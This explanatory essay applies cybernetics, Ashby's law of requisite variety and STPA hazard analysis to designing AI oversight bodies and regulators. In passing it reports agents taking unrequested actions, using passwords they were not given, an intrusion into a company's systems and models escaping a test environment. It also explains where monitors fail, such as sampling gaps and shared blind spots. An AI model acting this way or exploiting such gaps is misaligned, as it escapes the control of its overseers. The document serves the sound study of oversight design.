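# Cybernetics and control theory in the design of AI oversight bodies

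## The ideas from cybernetics and control theory

Cybernetics is the study of systems that steer by the results of their own actions. Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics concerned with when such steering succeeds, how fast it has to be and what has to be measured. Both developed around machines such as ships' steering engines, and researchers soon applied them to animals, firms and governments. Keeping AI systems within limits is the same kind of problem, because somebody has to notice when a system drifts towards a limit and push it back in time. An oversight body is any team or institution with that job, from a monitoring group inside an AI company to a public regulator.

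### The feedback loop

A household thermostat set to 20 °C illustrates the parts of a control loop. The air in the room is the governed system, the thing that has to stay within limits. Its temperature is the essential variable, the quantity that must stay within a set range (say 19 to 21 °C) for the heating to count as working. Opening a window in January is a disturbance, an event that pushes the essential variable towards its limit. When the sensor measures 19.2 °C, the thermostat applies a simple rule, comparing the reading with the setting, and turns on the heater. The heater is the lever, the means by which the decision changes the room. The sensor then measures again, and the loop repeats. Engineers call this negative feedback because the correction opposes the deviation. In positive feedback, the output adds to the deviation, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the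 squeal grows.

A thermostat reacts only to temperature, so it needs no information about what caused a change. It responds in the same way to an open window, a draught or a cold night. For the same reason, it cannot detect carbon monoxide from a faulty heater, which does not alter the temperature, and it will keep the heater running.

The same parts are easy to find in a company that runs AI agents, which are systems that use tools to take many actions in sequence with little human direction. One essential variable might be the number of times an agent uses a password it was not given, with a limit of zero. A log of the agents' actions is the sensor, an engineer on duty decides, and the lever is a command that cuts off the agent's access. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention, and points out that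 each can fail while the others work. Sensors can be biased, too coarse or late. Decision-makers can fail to act, or apply a rigid rule to a case it does not fit. An intervention can happen at the wrong time or in the wrong place.

Whether a feedback loop can work depends on four properties. Variety is the number of distinguishable states, events or responses a system has. A regulator with too little variety has no response to some conditions, just as a thermostat that controls only a heater cannot cool a hot room. Delay is the time between a change in the governed system and the effect of the correction. Observability is whether someone can work out the system's internal state from what the sensors measure. Controllability is whether the available controls can move the system to any chosen state.

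### Where the ideas come from

In *Cybernetics* (1948), the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field after the Greek word for steersman. During the Second World War, he had worked with the engineer Julian Bigelow on predicting the flight of aircraft for anti-aircraft guns. Afterwards, Wiener and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth looked for the same mathematics in living tissue. They loaded a cat's thigh muscle until a tap set off rhythmic contractions, then calculated the rhythm using engineers' methods for machines that overcorrect and swing back and forth. They calculated a rate of about 13.9 contractions a second, while the observed rate ranged from 7 to 30 but mostly lay between 12 and 17. This was a good result for a method borrowed from machinery, and evidence of this sort made the wider ambition of cybernetics plausible.

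Wiener also showed that a feedback loop can have all its parts and still fail. If a ship steers by gyrocompass and its steering engine turns the rudder at a speed proportional to the ship's deviation from its course, no strength of feedback will make the ship stable. A second loop fixes this by making the engine respond to the difference between the ship's deviation and the rudder's current angle, which takes into account the correction already under way. A regulator can make the same mistake by opening a fourth investigation because the first three have not yet lowered the number of incidents, without considering the effect those three may still have.

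In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the English psychiatrist Ross Ashby made the subject more general. He wanted a theory that would cover any machine, so he studied what systems do rather than what they are made of. He started with all the behaviours a system could produce, where earlier scientists would have tried to explain the one it did produce. This approach leads directly to counting possibilities, and from it came the law of requisite variety, which relates a regulator's stock of responses to the disturbances it faces.

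In 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman made control theory more exact by giving mathematical conditions for observability and controllability, so that a designer could test a system for both before building a controller. Stafford Beer, a British consultant who had worked in the steel industry, applied cybernetics to organisations, first to companies and then, in the early 1970s, to Chile's national economy in Project Cybersyn. Beer asked what an organisation needs to survive in a changing environment, and the designer of an oversight body has to answer a similar question.

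### Three kinds of oversight body

A company's internal monitoring team is the oversight body closest to the governed system. It can read the logs of the company's agents, and the company can stop a model without anyone's permission. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by late September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were working with outside researchers to examine tens of thousands of episodes in which agents had done things nobody asked for, and that OpenAI had paused training for the second time since July. No public body can intervene as quickly. The weakness is that the company deciding whether to pause also loses money for as long as the pause lasts.

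Government testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, examine models from outside. The American counterpart is a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, and NIST (2025) announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Morales 2026, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*), and by October the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

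According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the centre reaches voluntary agreements with developers and leads evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, above all in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In control terms, the centre is mainly a sensor. It can find that a model is dangerous, but the voluntary agreements leave it to the developer or another part of government to act. The centre is also small. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026), an opinion piece in favour of stricter rules, puts its budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion that the US Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs.

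A regulator with legal powers can compel companies to act. The main example is the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. Legal powers alone do not give a regulator the capacity to monitor companies or act on what it finds. Parekh, drawing on reporting by the *New York Times*, puts the Commission's AI safety unit at about 40 people, and the Commission appointed the 60-member scientific panel on frontier models only in June 2026.

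### The clocks of AI and of government

All three kinds of body have a delay, and whether it is long or short depends on how fast the governed system changes. Some changes in AI happen faster than others.

Agents act the fastest. A single step, such as running a command or opening a file, can take seconds, and an agent can finish a whole operation within a day. Kornbluh, writing on November 30, 2026, cites a security firm's statement that its AI agents got into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. At ten seconds per step, an agent could take more than 4,000 steps in 12 hours. If a monitoring team reviews its logs once a day and a 12-hour intrusion starts at a random time, there is a 50% chance that the intrusion will end before the next review.

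New models arrive every few months. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and NIST dates the release of the next version, GLM-5.3, to August 14, 59 days later. One interval at one company is too little to establish an average, but it suggests roughly how quickly a testing institute has to finish an evaluation for the result to apply to the newest model. The time available may also be shrinking. Kornbluh cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, and that the main reason is the growing share of the work done by AI.

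Laws can take years to pass and put into effect. Parekh recounts that the Commission proposed the AI Act in early 2021, some 18 months before ChatGPT appeared, with uses such as facial recognition in mind. The EU adopted it in 2024 and has since delayed some of its main rules for high-risk systems. At one release every 59 days, a model would have gone through about 18 new versions in the three years between proposal and adoption. In Washington, two members of the House of Representatives drafted a bill in April 2026 to require safety testing, but it had made no progress five months later. Even the faster proposals are slow compared with the pace of releases. A framework by Senator Mark Kelly, which Kornbluh describes approvingly, would give federal agencies six months to write safety standards, which is time for about three releases.

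Laws don't necessarily have to change as quickly as agents do. A householder may change a thermostat's setting twice a year while the heater switches on and off all day. This works because the slow decision sets the target and the fast ones maintain it. Similarly, a statute can set limits for years if a quicker body enforces them. Problems arise when a disturbance develops quickly but the only body with the power to correct it acts slowly, or when the governed system changes so much between when a rule is drafted and when it is first applied that the rule no longer fits.

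### Why an institution is not a thermostat

The founders of cybernetics disagreed about how far such comparisons hold. Ashby hoped the new methods would help against social and economic ills that had been too complex for science. But he also held that when two fields turn out to be alike, the laws of one can't be used to prove the laws of the other. They can only suggest ideas, though these may be very fruitful. Wiener was far more doubtful, and thought that friends who expected cybernetics to cure society had false hopes.

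Wiener saw two problems with studying societies statistically, and both apply to AI. First, useful statistics require long runs of data under roughly constant conditions, which societies seldom provide. Figures for the steel industry before and after the Bessemer process, a cheaper way of making steel, do not belong in one series. An oversight body has the same problem if the system it oversees changes every two months, since last spring's incident rate describes a model that many users no longer use. Second, in social matters the observer disturbs what he observes. "An investigation of the stock market is likely to upset the stock market," Wiener wrote. A company, unlike the air around a thermometer, may well change its behaviour when it learns which tests a regulator will run.

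A thermostat also has one setting and one owner, whereas institutions have to choose and revise their goals, often among several people who want different things. Chin and colleagues find engineering definitions of control too narrow for social systems, because a schoolteacher or a political party can be in control without the physical interventions those definitions require. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They also require that the goals of a system's parts agree well enough with one another and with those of the whole, a condition that doesn't apply to a thermostat.

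CAISSI illustrates how hard it can be to describe an oversight body as a control loop. The centre tests models for dangers, but according to NIST's page it must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Its chain of command has also been unsettled. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, after coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. A diagram of the loop would show a single "decision" box, although at least two offices were involved in practice.

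For these reasons a designer has to check the assumptions behind each borrowed result, and some results assume more than others. Ashby's law is a counting argument, so it applies to a ministry or a monitoring team once someone can list the disturbances, the responses and the acceptable outcomes. The textbook limits on delay assume more, because they require a system that responds in proportion to each input and in the same way every time. Kalman's conditions, in their original form, apply to linear systems whose equations are known, and nobody has written such equations for an AI company.

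## Deciding what the body must keep within limits

A designer can't apply any result from control theory until somebody has drawn the loop. That takes five decisions:

1. Name the governed system and mark its boundary, so that everyone knows which models, people and procedures fall inside it.
2. Choose the essential variables and give each one a limit.
3. List the sensors that measure those variables and the levers that can move them.
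4. Name the person or office that decides when to use each lever.
5. Set a maximum time for every link in the loop.

Choosing the boundary and the essential variables takes the most judgement, because good sensors and fast decisions do not help a body that measures the wrong thing.

### Choosing the goal

According to Chin and colleagues, control, in the sense of setting and reaching goals, requires four things: a working loop, requisite variety (enough different responses to handle the disturbances), agreement between the goals of the parts and those of the whole, and the ability to set goals and change them when they prove unattainable or unwanted.

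If a statute fixes the limits an oversight body must maintain and nobody has the power to revise them, the body's feedback loop can work well but keep to an outdated target. Teams within the body can also have goals that conflict with its purpose. A testing team whose budget depends on how many evaluations it finishes has a reason to prefer quick tests, even if the body exists to find dangers that only slow tests reveal.

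Most definitions of AI loss of control concern whether people can constrain what the AI does. Chin and colleagues ask whether people keep control of the things they care about, such as a reliable food supply. People can lose one kind of control without losing the other. If AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts, judges may lose the ability to reach sound verdicts, even though every model did what its user asked and no AI gained control of anything. An oversight body that counted only disobedient models would miss this problem. It could detect the problem by tracking verdicts that rest on forged evidence, and might fix it by changing the rules of evidence without changing any model.

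The drawback of the wider view is that a body responsible for everything people care about has no boundary and can influence very little of what it is responsible for. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to analysing hazards in engineered systems, suggests a way round this by separating losses from hazards. A loss is a harm people want to avoid, and a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. At a nuclear power plant, deaths are a loss, and whether they occur depends partly on the wind, which engineers cannot control. The release of radioactive material is a hazard, which engineers can prevent. The boundary should therefore enclose the parts that the designers can influence.

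For an oversight body, this means starting from the loss and then choosing a specific essential variable that measures the hazard. The *STPA Handbook* warns against using the word "unsafe" to describe a hazard, because it doesn't specify which condition to prevent. Instead of "the model behaves unsafely", the description could be "an agent holds a password that nobody gave it", which a sensor can detect.

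### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control from oversight in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. In their terms, control is operational and acts before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight either works through policy and governance or reviews what has already happened, so that people can detect failures, repair damage and give companies reasons to improve. Most oversight bodies need both. For example, a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses, but this prevents failures only if somebody uses the findings to change the system.

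Designers can control a system before it runs by building in limits, such as confining an agent to a sandbox, a closed computing environment. These limits are enough without human supervision only if designers can specify the system and every situation in which the limits must hold. They can do that for a fuel-injection pump, but not for an agent whose tasks and surroundings keep changing. Oversight at this stage consists of audits and red-teaming, which need expert staff, precisely defined risks and time before launch. It fails when testers don't foresee a problem or when they concentrate on the problems that are easiest to test.

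A supervisor of a running system has to notice a problem, understand it and intervene before the harm occurs. Some systems are too fast for this and others are too hard to understand. When a language model changes the code of a complex program, even the program's developers often can't tell what the change will affect. A person who only approves decisions the software has already made adds little beyond the appearance of supervision.

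Once a failure has happened, only oversight is possible. It depends on detecting the failure, and it can repair the damage only if the failure can be undone, as when a bank reverses a fraudulent payment. Reviewing the failure can still teach other firms and encourage caution, but Manheim and Homewood judge this not enough to prevent loss of control of AI systems.

Whether supervision counts as control or oversight can depend on where the designer draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. If the boundary encloses only the machines, the inspector is overseeing them from outside, but if it encloses the whole factory floor, the inspector is part of the control system. In both cases, they ask developers to document each method of supervision, including the risk it addresses, the conditions it depends on,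 how it can fail and when someone will review it. The time limits in the loop give a practical test of which label applies. If a correction regularly arrives after the harm, the body is practising oversight at that point, even if the body calls it control in its procedures.

### Formal control theory at every level

Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that control theory should be central to alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Perrier thinks much of that research consists of observations about particular models that don't generalise, and that it lacks a shared map of where each safety measure acts. Perrier proposes a stack of ten layers, each with its own states, measurements and controls. The bottom four run from hardware to the model's architecture, with controls such as power supply and job scheduling. The middle three cover training,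 behaviour and the model's internal workings. The top three cover human preferences and safety rules, groups of interacting agents, and society. A harm that appears in society may need to be corrected in a much lower layer, for instance by changing the training data.

A toy model connects two of the layers. In training, the model's weights w (the numbers that determine its behaviour) change at each step:

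w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + ξ(t)

Here u is the update that the designer chooses, and ξ is random noise from training on small batches of data. A safety score y then depends on the weights:

y(t) = c·w(t) + v(t)

The vector c gives the effect of each weight on the score, and v is random variation in the output. The aim is to keep y close to a target.

Even if the designer can always choose the update that would return the weights to their ideal values, the score still varies because every step adds new noise. If training noise and output noise are independent and add standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4 to the score, the combined standard deviation is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. To keep a toxicity score below a limit of 5 about 97.7% of the time, assuming the noise is normally distributed, the designer has to aim for 4, two standard deviations below the limit. An oversight body needs a similar margin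 because it can't remove all the variation in what it governs.

The obvious objection is that nobody knows c for a real language model, and safety isn't a weighted sum of the model's weights. Perrier replies that control theory also has tools for noisy and partly unknown systems, which can at least estimate how uncertain the control is. That reply is reasonable for training and testing, where engineers can collect plenty of data, but much weaker for companies and governments. For them, the stack is better used as a checklist of places to look for sensors and levers.

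### Checking the drawing with hazard analysis

System-theoretic hazard analysis needs only a drawing, so it suits institutions better than methods that require equations. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) set out the underlying theory, STAMP. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. Older methods trace an accident back through a chain of failures, such as a broken valve or a human error.

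STPA applies this theory in four steps. Analysts first identify the losses and hazards. They then draw the control structure, with each controller above whatever it controls, commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. Next, they ask how each command could be unsafe. A controller might fail to give it, give it when it causes a hazard, give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or apply it for too long or too short a time. Finally, they work out why each of these might happen, for example because the controller's model of the system is wrong.

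The drawing alone can reveal flaws. One office may be issuing orders without the information it needs, another may receive the information but have no power to act on it, and two controllers may be able to give conflicting commands. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, adds three management questions for every loop: who is responsible, what authority they have to act, and how others hold them accountable.

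There is still little evidence that STPA works for AI. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied it to a published AI safety scenario and found that it can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) leaves open whether the method works for systems that learn their behaviour from data rather than follow a written procedure. That question matters less for the loop around a model, which consists largely of people, rules and reporting lines.

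One published use concerns Avola, a program that applies written welfare rules for a Dutch municipality and recommends whether an applicant is eligible for benefits. A caseworker makes the final decision. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of Avola with eight people from the municipality, the ombudsman's office and civil society groups. Most of them helped to map the system, and the researchers then carried out the full analysis. The losses included wrongful denial of benefits and the inability to contest a decision. One unsafe control action was a caseworker approving a wrong recommendation, perhaps because the applicant's records were out of date and the caseworker trusted the software.

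Complaints ought to correct such errors, but they went to the caseworker responsible for each case. Unless someone combined them, a repeated error would look like a series of separate disputes, and the municipality would never ask the developer for a fix. In its rights assessment, the municipality gave no error rate and described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". de Troya and colleagues found no evidence of rights violations in that assessment, so their scenarios describe only possible routes to harm. The city's public register of algorithms alone would not have revealed those routes.

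### A loop for a regulator of frontier models

Suppose a national regulator oversees frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, and wants to prevent AI-assisted attacks on the power grid. The loss is a blackout. The hazard exists when people or agents can use a model that is able to plan such an attack and its safeguard against requests to do so isn't working. The governed system includes the model, its safeguards and the staff who run it, from the model's first use inside the company. The essential variable is the number of hours the hazard lasts, which the regulator limits to 72.

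| Link | What happens | Owner | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | Test the safeguard with a set of dangerous requests | Company's safety team | Every 24 hours |
| Report | Send any failure to the regulator | Named company officer | 12 hours |
| Decide | Order a repair or a restriction on access | Regulator's duty officer | 12 hours |
| Act | Carry out the order | Company's head of operations | 6 hours |
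| Check | Repeat the test from outside | Regulator's testing team | 6 hours |

In the worst case, the safeguard fails just after a test, and the company carries out the order 54 hours later. The regulator confirms at 60 hours whether the repair worked. If it didn't, 12 hours remain to carry out a second order and check the result.

The body can now apply STPA's questions to the order to restrict access. The duty officer might accept the company's promise of a quick repair and not give the order. Giving it could cause harm if users moved to an older model with a weaker safeguard. It could come too late, after someone had obtained a plan of attack. The officer could also lift it too soon, after the safeguard had passed a single test. Each answer suggests a requirement, such as checking the older model before restricting access to the new one.

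### Common errors in drawing the loop

A regulator short of staff may be tempted to make paperwork its essential variable, since documents take little staff time to inspect. Leveson describes an example from Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, where a reactor exploded during a restart in 2014. Everyone believed that the catalyst couldn't react with ethylbenzene, the liquid used to warm the reactor. Tests had once shown this, but the composition of the catalyst had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. At annual inspections, regulators checked that the company had the right written procedures and made a few spot checks on whether staff followed them. They could not have learned from a complete set of procedures that the chemistry had changed. An evaluation report on an AI model has the same weakness if the company later updates the model.

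*Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (Simons and Broniatowski, 2026) studied the gap between paperwork and results by having a language model play four roles at a lender. The model applied NIST's framework for managing AI risk to a series of problems and wrote 120 responses. All 120 turned the framework into suitable tasks for the role, but only 57 produced what the study counted as governance value, such as getting a warning to someone who could order a correction, and only 22 plausibly reduced a risk. The results show how easily a framework can generate activity without reducing risk, but they describe written answers, which a language model also scored, and can't predict what real lenders would do.

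Another error is to draw the boundary at public release. This leaves out models that companies use internally and may never release. It also starts the regulator's work too late for open-weight models, because the developer generally can't supervise them once others download and run them. The boundary can also be too narrow in other ways. *Rights-Based AI in Cyber–Physical Systems* (Niazi, Hassani and Lee, 2026) argues that oversight of AI in public services should cover the whole process, from data to decision to action. The lending simulation gives this some support. With a conventional credit-scoring model, 17 of 60 responses plausibly reduced risk, compared with 5 of 60 for a language-model assistant, whose risks lay largely in how staff relied on it.

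A loop that looks complete on paper can break if nobody is responsible for one of its links. In the simulation, all 30 responses from the role of a senior executive produced governance value, but only 3 of 30 did so from the role of the system's owner, who was closest to the problems and had little authority to correct them. Time limits also fail if nobody is there to meet them. If the regulator in the example has no duty officer at weekends, a report that arrives at 6 p.m. on Friday waits 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. Sensing and reporting can take up to 36 hours before that, so the hazard may have lasted 99 hours before anyone at the regulator reads about it.

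## Checking that the body has enough different responses

Even if every link in a loop has an owner and a time limit, the loop can fail because the person on duty has no response that fits the incident. Ashby's law of requisite variety sets a minimum for how many different responses a regulator needs.

### Ashby's table

Ashby derived the law from a game. One player, D (for disturbance), picks a row of a table. The other, R (for regulator), sees the choice and picks a column. The entry where the row and column meet is the outcome.

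| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | b | a | c |
| **2** | a | c | b |
| **3** | c | b | a |

Suppose R wants the outcome a. R can get it every time by answering row 1 with β, row 2 with α and row 3 with γ, and could also force b or c. If R loses column γ, no choice in row 3 gives a, and R can't guarantee b or c across all three rows either. If R has only one column left, D alone decides the outcome.

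No column in this table contains the same outcome twice, so a single response turns different disturbances into different outcomes. The law, which Ashby summarized as only "variety can destroy variety", depends on this assumption. With c columns, any one outcome can then cover at most c rows, so a table with r rows leaves at least r/c different outcomes, whatever R does.

The law gives a minimum number of outcomes, and the actual number can be higher. In another of Ashby's tables, with nine rows and three columns, the law's minimum is three outcomes, but the entries are arranged so that R can't get below five. *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (Cody, Shadab and colleagues, 2022) writes the law as an equation for the smallest possible variety of outcomes, but this is accurate only if the entries are arranged as favourably as possible. So a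 body that passes the counting test still has to check each row.

### Counting in bits

Larger numbers are easier to count in bits, because division becomes subtraction. Suppose an oversight body faces 64 kinds of incident (6 bits) and has 8 responses (3 bits). The difference is 3 bits, so at least 8 different outcomes remain. If only one outcome is acceptable, at most 8 of the 64 kinds of incident can end in it, one for each response, and at least 56 end badly even if the staff make no mistakes.

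Ashby also proved a version that allows for how often things happen. It uses Shannon entropy, written H, which measures in bits how uncertain something is on average. Let D be the disturbance, R the response and E the outcome. H(R|D) means the uncertainty that remains about the response once the disturbance is known. The joint uncertainty of disturbance and response can be split in two ways:

H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R)

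The assumption about columns becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), meaning that under a fixed response the outcomes are at least as uncertain as the disturbances. Substituting this gives:

H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R)

The right-hand side is the joint uncertainty of response and outcome, which is never more than H(R) + H(E). Therefore:

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R)

The term H(R|D) penalizes inconsistency. If staff pick among the eight responses at random, H(R) and H(R|D) are both 3 bits and cancel out. With 64 equally likely kinds of incident, the uncertainty of the outcome is then 6 bits, the same as it would be with only one response.

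A body also has less control over outcomes when its staff choose the same response out of habit. Suppose they send a warning letter in 90% of cases and divide the rest equally among the other seven responses. H(R) is then only about 0.75 bits, equivalent to fewer than two equally likely responses. At least 5.25 bits of uncertainty therefore remain, equivalent to about 38 equally likely outcomes.

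Entropy can be a misleading measure for a body that exists to prevent disasters. A type of incident with a probability of 1 in 10,000 adds only about 0.001 bits to H(D), so a regulator could ignore it and barely change its score. For rare and severe incidents, counting rows and giving each equal weight is safer.

### When one response covers many incidents

One of Ashby's exercises concerns a butler expecting one of three guests. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. The butler can serve whichever guest comes, because sherry suits both men and gin suits Mrs B. The whisky adds to the cellar's variety but suits none of the guests.

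The same grouping can remove the shortfall in the larger example. If each response produces the same outcome for k different disturbances, Ashby's minimum falls by log₂ k. Suppose the 64 kinds of incident fall into eight groups of eight, and every incident in a group has the same remedy, such as cancelling a password. Then k is 8 and the minimum becomes 6 − 3 − 3 = 0 bits, or a single outcome. Staff also need to recognise only the group an incident belongs to.

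Some disturbances need no active response. Ashby compared a tortoise, whose shell blocks most blows without any decision, with a fencer, who has to see each thrust and parry it. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference page on cybernetics, subtracts this passive protection from the variety a regulator must match. A sandbox that stops 48 of the 64 kinds of incident leaves 16, or 4 bits. Eight responses then fall short by 1 bit, compared with 3 bits without the sandbox.

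Shutdown is the extreme case of a shared remedy. The table below shows a few entries for a company that runs AI agents.

| Incident | Cut off one agent's access | Restore the previous version | Shut down the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent uses a password it was not given | Safe, service running | Unsafe, password still valid | Safe, service stopped |
| An update weakens a safeguard | Unsafe, other agents affected | Safe, service running | Safe, service stopped |
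| Someone publishes a stolen copy of the model | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

If safety is the only essential variable, shutdown is enough for the first two rows. If the service must also keep running, the company needs both narrower responses and must be able to tell which one applies. No response in the table works on the stolen copy, so the company has to prevent the theft or find a response that works outside its own computers.

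If shutdown is the only response, the service could miss its availability target. A target of 99% allows 87.6 hours of downtime a year, enough for 14 shutdowns of six hours each. If each of the 64 kinds of incident happened once, the service would be off for 384 hours and available for only 95.6% of the year. Managers would therefore have a strong reason to hesitate before shutting it down.

### One-off audits and the EU's evaluators

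A regulator's table has to grow as new disturbances appear. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (Gershenson, 2014) gives the example of an industrial robot that installs four types of screw and so has to distinguish four situations. If the factory adds two types, the robot has to handle six. An AI agent can introduce new disturbances even when nobody changes its job, because it chooses its own route through a task.

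Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, concludes that a single audit is the wrong class of mechanism if it is the only oversight of a fleet of such agents. The audit happens once, while the agents keep producing new behaviour. Suppose the fleet meets one of 16 equally likely situations each week, independently of the week before, which gives 4 bits a week and 208 bits a year. An auditor who can give four verdicts has at most 2 bits of response. The auditor chooses before the situations arise, so the verdict can't depend on them, and under the law's assumptions the verdict removes none of the 208 bits.

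Janssen describes this as an application of Ashby's law, not a proof, and the caution is justified because an audit can impose lasting limits. If the auditor requires a sandbox, the sandbox still works months later in unforeseen situations, as the tortoise's shell does. Anyone relying on a one-off audit should therefore list the limits it imposed and check which later incidents they would block, since a certificate that imposes no limits blocks no incidents.

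The European Commission can respond in several ways. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrections, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. But it may not have enough people to use these powers. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit has 36 staff.

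Official figures are slightly higher. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* quotes a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, who put the AI safety unit at over 40 people and the whole AI Office at more than 140. The *New York Times* estimate of about 40 fits her reply and is the better round number. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies, but did not say how many would join the safety unit.

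Headcount alone doesn't show that the unit will fail. Suppose a thorough evaluation takes four people six weeks. Forty people doing nothing else could finish about 87 evaluations a year. Ten developers that each released a model every 59 days, the interval between Z.ai's two releases last summer, would release about 62 models a year. Under these assumptions, the unit could evaluate every model, but it would have little time left for investigations, negotiations or emergencies.

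The range of skills matters as much as the number of people. Virkkunen said that most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Forty security specialists can run many tests of a model's hacking ability and still be unable to judge whether it gives useful advice on growing a virus. Hiring from AI companies would help, but Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that the office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn $1 million or more.

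More staff would not fill every gap, because the body has no legal power to respond to some incidents. According to a *New York Times* report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), it was unclear whether the AI Act covered the escape of OpenAI's models from a test environment in July, since the Act generally exempts testing before release. The row for this incident in Ashby's table may have no acceptable entry, and only a change in the law or its interpretation could add one.

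### Reducing the load and adding responses

A body with too few responses has two remedies, each with drawbacks. It can reduce the variety that reaches it, using what cyberneticists call attenuators, or increase the variety of what it can do, using amplifiers. Beer made both central to his theory of management.

| Type | Means | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attenuator | Categories | Treat all password leaks as one kind of incident | Staff choose the wrong remedy if a category mixes different problems |
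| Attenuator | Thresholds | Report only incidents that cost over €1 million | Small harms go unseen, though 500 incidents of €10,000 cost €5 million |
| Attenuator | Sampling | Read 1% of agents' logs | Staff miss most rare events |
| Amplifier | Delegation | Let company engineers cut off access under standing orders | Decisions vary, and the engineers may have other priorities |
| Amplifier | Outside auditors | Hire biologists to test for dangerous advice | Fees, security risks and dependence on whoever pays |
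| Amplifier | AI tools | Have a model read every log | Computing power, false alarms and shared blind spots |

A category is safe to use if at least one response is acceptable for every incident in it. Otherwise, it hides a difference that staff need to know about. Janssen describes two agents at one firm, one allowed to read confidential documents about a deal and the other allowed to send messages to a trading desk. A log that sorts each action into "allowed" or "forbidden" shows two allowed actions. A breach occurs if information from the documents reaches the traders, but the log does not record the link between the two actions.

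Categories can also help a regulator compare companies. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind safety claims, such as what a company counts as "safe", what it accepts as a conclusive evaluation and when it stops testing. Companies could still make their own choices but would have to disclose them. The AI Office could then compare answers to the same few questions instead of reading reports that each define safety differently. It would still need a way to respond to answers it found inadequate.

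Sampling is a reasonable way to find widespread faults but a poor defence against a single disastrous act. If staff read a random 1% of sessions and an agent misbehaves in only one, they have a 99% chance of missing it. If it misbehaves in 100 sessions, they have a 63% chance of seeing at least one of them, and if it misbehaves in 300, a 95% chance.

An AI monitor may make the same mistakes as the system it watches. Two monitors can also share mistakes. Two that each miss 10% of incidents will together miss only 1% if their failures are independent. If both are built on the same model and fail on the same cases, they will still miss 10%, so the second monitor catches no additional incidents.

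*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) turns amplification into a test that a company could fail. The variety that people can handle, multiplied by the gain from their tools, must at least equal the peak variety of the agents' behaviour. The test is sensible, but it is easy to measure workload instead of variety. Suppose five reviewers can each decide 60 cases a day and the agents produce 30,000. The reviewers need tools that multiply their capacity by 100. But if all 30,000 cases are alike, the reviewers need only one kind of response. A designer has to check separately whether the reviewers can handle the number of kinds of case and the number of cases.

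### What the good regulator theorem proves

In 1970, Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant published a theorem that writers on AI oversight often cite alongside the law of requisite variety. They concluded that regulating a system requires making a model of it. The theorem proves much less than this if "model" has its ordinary meaning, so it doesn't show that overseeing an AI system requires understanding how it works inside.

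*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* reconstructs the proof. The system is in some random state, which the regulator sees exactly. The regulator chooses a response, and the state and response together determine the outcome. A regulator is "good" if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible and uses no unnecessary randomness.

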